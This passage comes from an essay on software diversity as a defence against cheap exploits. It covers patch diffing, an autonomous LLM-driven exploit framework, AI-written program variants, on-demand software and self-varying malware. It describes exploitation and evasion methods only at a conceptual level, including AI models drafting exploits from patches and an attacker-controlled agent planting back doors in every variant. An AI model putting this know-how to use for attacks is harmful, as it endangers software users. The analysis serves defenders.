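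Diversity may even become more important as exploits get cheaper. A $100,000 price for the first exploit deters many attackers even when the machines are identical. A $2,000 price deters few, so the main remaining limit on a mass attack is the cost of adapting the exploit to each variant. This holds only if that adaptation cost, a, falls more slowly than the cost of the first exploit, F, and AI could reduce both.

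### Do unique copies hide what a patch repairs?

Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug", and attackers have begun to automate comparing old and new versions. Riley describes a framework called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server that also held data taken from victims. The framework continuously compares popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, uses several language models to draft an exploit for any flaw it identifies, and runs the exploit without human involvement. In its previous quarterly report, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack of this kind.

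Franz's unique binaries were meant to prevent such comparisons. He wrote that a vendor could update each user's software by sending a complete new variant, or by building the new version with the same seed as the user's old copy and sending only the differences as a small patch.

The small patch has a serious weakness, because an attacker can install the program and accept the update like any other customer. The attacker then has the versions from before and after the repair. Both come from the same seed, so most of the random choices should be the same and the repair should be fairly easy to see. Franz's method still protects against someone who intercepts another user's update.

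A complete new variant built from a new seed hides the repair better, since the old and new files differ almost everywhere. But diversification, unlike obfuscation, isn't designed to hide what the code does, so an attacker could match functions by what they do and look for the one whose behaviour has changed. A model that can reconstruct source code from a program file seems well suited to this, though the Windows patch tests did not include diversified files.

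If the source code is public, neither method hides anything. Mythos Preview built its exploits for known Linux flaws from each flaw's public identifier and a reference to the source code change that fixed it, so it didn't have to compare two binaries to find the flaw. A diversifying compiler also can't protect web applications distributed as source code, because there is no compiled file to vary.

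Even an attacker who learns about a flaw from a patch has to adapt the exploit to each victim's variant. For open-source software, unique binaries can therefore increase the effort per target (a) but barely change the up-front effort (F). Carlini and colleagues advise installing updates faster, which fixes the flaw itself.

### Variants written by AI

Lundquist and colleagues proposed generating variants that might not share a logic error through program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that meets a formal specification. Synthesis tools normally look for one good solution and discard the rest, but Lundquist and colleagues wanted to keep the others as variants.

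They tried this on a toy problem with two stored numbers, r1 and r2, and eight simple operations. The tool had to find a sequence that left r1 equal to 4. Its results included:

- Set r1 to 6, subtract 1, then subtract 1 again.
- Do the same, but copy r1 to r2 before the last subtraction. The copy has no effect on the answer.
- Set r2 to 1, add 1, copy it to r1, then double r1.

The second result is much like a NOP inserted by a compiler. The third uses a different method to reach the answer, and the researchers got it just by changing the order of their list of operations.

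Synthesis guarantees that every variant meets the specification, but the specification may leave out something important for security. In an example from Lundquist and colleagues, the specification for a sorting program would require the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input, but probably wouldn't list every library function with a known flaw. People also usually write the program's overall structure and leave only small gaps for the tool to fill, so a mistake in the structure appears in every variant.

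Language models can write much larger programs from looser instructions, but without the guarantee. *Rising From the Ashes*, which proposes using AI agents to generate variants, argues that an agent needs to be built and checked only once, and that many systems can then use copies of it. It also warns that the agents must be secure. An attacker who took control of one could put the same back door in every variant it wrote.

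A more ordinary risk is that rewriting adds new bugs. *PatchyBFT* calculates that if attackers can find and exploit 3.7% of bugs, its fault-tolerant systems are still protected when rewriting adds faults to as many as 10% of their functions, provided the faults in different replicas are at least 90% independent. The paper could not show that real faults are that independent, and Campos found that AI-written programs still tend to fail together.

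The calculation works because the replicas check one another, so an attacker has to take over several at once. Suppose 100 of a program's 1,000 rewritten functions each contain one new bug. At the same 3.7%, about four of those bugs would be exploitable. In a fault-tolerant system, the other replicas could limit the damage, but an ordinary computer has no other replicas, so any one of the four bugs might let an attacker in.

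Lundquist and colleagues suggest that a developer might leave a flaw unrepaired if it affects only a few variants, since limiting the reach of flaws is the purpose of diversity. That may be reasonable for the population as a whole, but the people running those variants would probably want the flaw fixed. Lundquist and colleagues also warn that if all the variants have new flaws of a predictable kind, they form another monoculture. This could easily happen if one language model writes every variant, because language models tend to repeat their own mistakes.

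### Software made for one user

Some diversity may appear without planning. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines people asking an AI to write a program when they need one and perhaps deleting it afterwards. Attackers usually wouldn't have a copy to study, and a short-lived program would give them little time to find its flaws. Schneier considers this variety an advantage for defenders.

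If every target ran a completely separate program, an attacker would have to pay F, rather than a, for each one. At $2,000 each, attacking 10,000 targets would cost $20 million. But F may be much lower for these programs. Schneier says that the programs AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people requesting them don't understand security. If finding and exploiting a flaw in each program cost only $50, attacking all 10,000 would cost $500,000, about the same as attacking 10,000 variants of one well-made program at $50 each.

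An attacker doesn't always need a copy of a program to look for flaws in it. Anyone who can reach a custom invoicing website can try changing the invoice number in the web address to see whether the site checks permissions. Many custom programs will probably use the same libraries, so a flaw in one library could affect every program that uses it. Schneier adds that some instant software will stay in use for a long time, and that people will upload some of it to shared collections where attackers can download it.

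Custom software also makes defence harder to share. Schneier hopes that defenders will pool what they learn, so that a flaw one user finds is soon repaired for everyone. If a program has only one user, nobody else is likely to find its flaws first and report them.

### Malware that varies itself

Attackers use diversity to avoid detection. Antivirus software often recognises malware by its signature, a pattern in the file. Like an exploit, a signature only has to be written once to work on every identical copy. If every copy of the malware is different, the same formula applies to defenders, with F as the effort of writing the first signature and a as the effort of adapting it to each copy.

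Lundquist and colleagues describe two common ways to diversify malware. Polymorphic malware encrypts most of its code and decrypts it when it runs, but encrypted data has statistical properties that can reveal the malware. Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code each time it spreads, making much the same changes as a diversifying compiler. Malware authors have more freedom than software vendors because most malware doesn't need to run fast.

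An experimental system called Frankenstein assembled each new copy of a piece of malware from parts of ordinary programs already on the victim's machine, so that the copy looked statistically like harmless software. Lundquist and colleagues feared that program synthesis would make such variation easier and might let attackers tailor each copy to a particular defence.

Attackers have started using AI to disguise malware. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* mentions Russian groups that did this with AI-generated decoy code. Defenders can monitor what a program does, since malware that steals passwords has to read them however its code is arranged. Monitoring takes more computing power than checking a file for a known pattern, so antivirus products have relied heavily on patterns.

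When memory layouts are randomised, malware that spreads by exploiting memory corruption has to find or guess the addresses on each new victim. Changing the malware's own code doesn't help with this.
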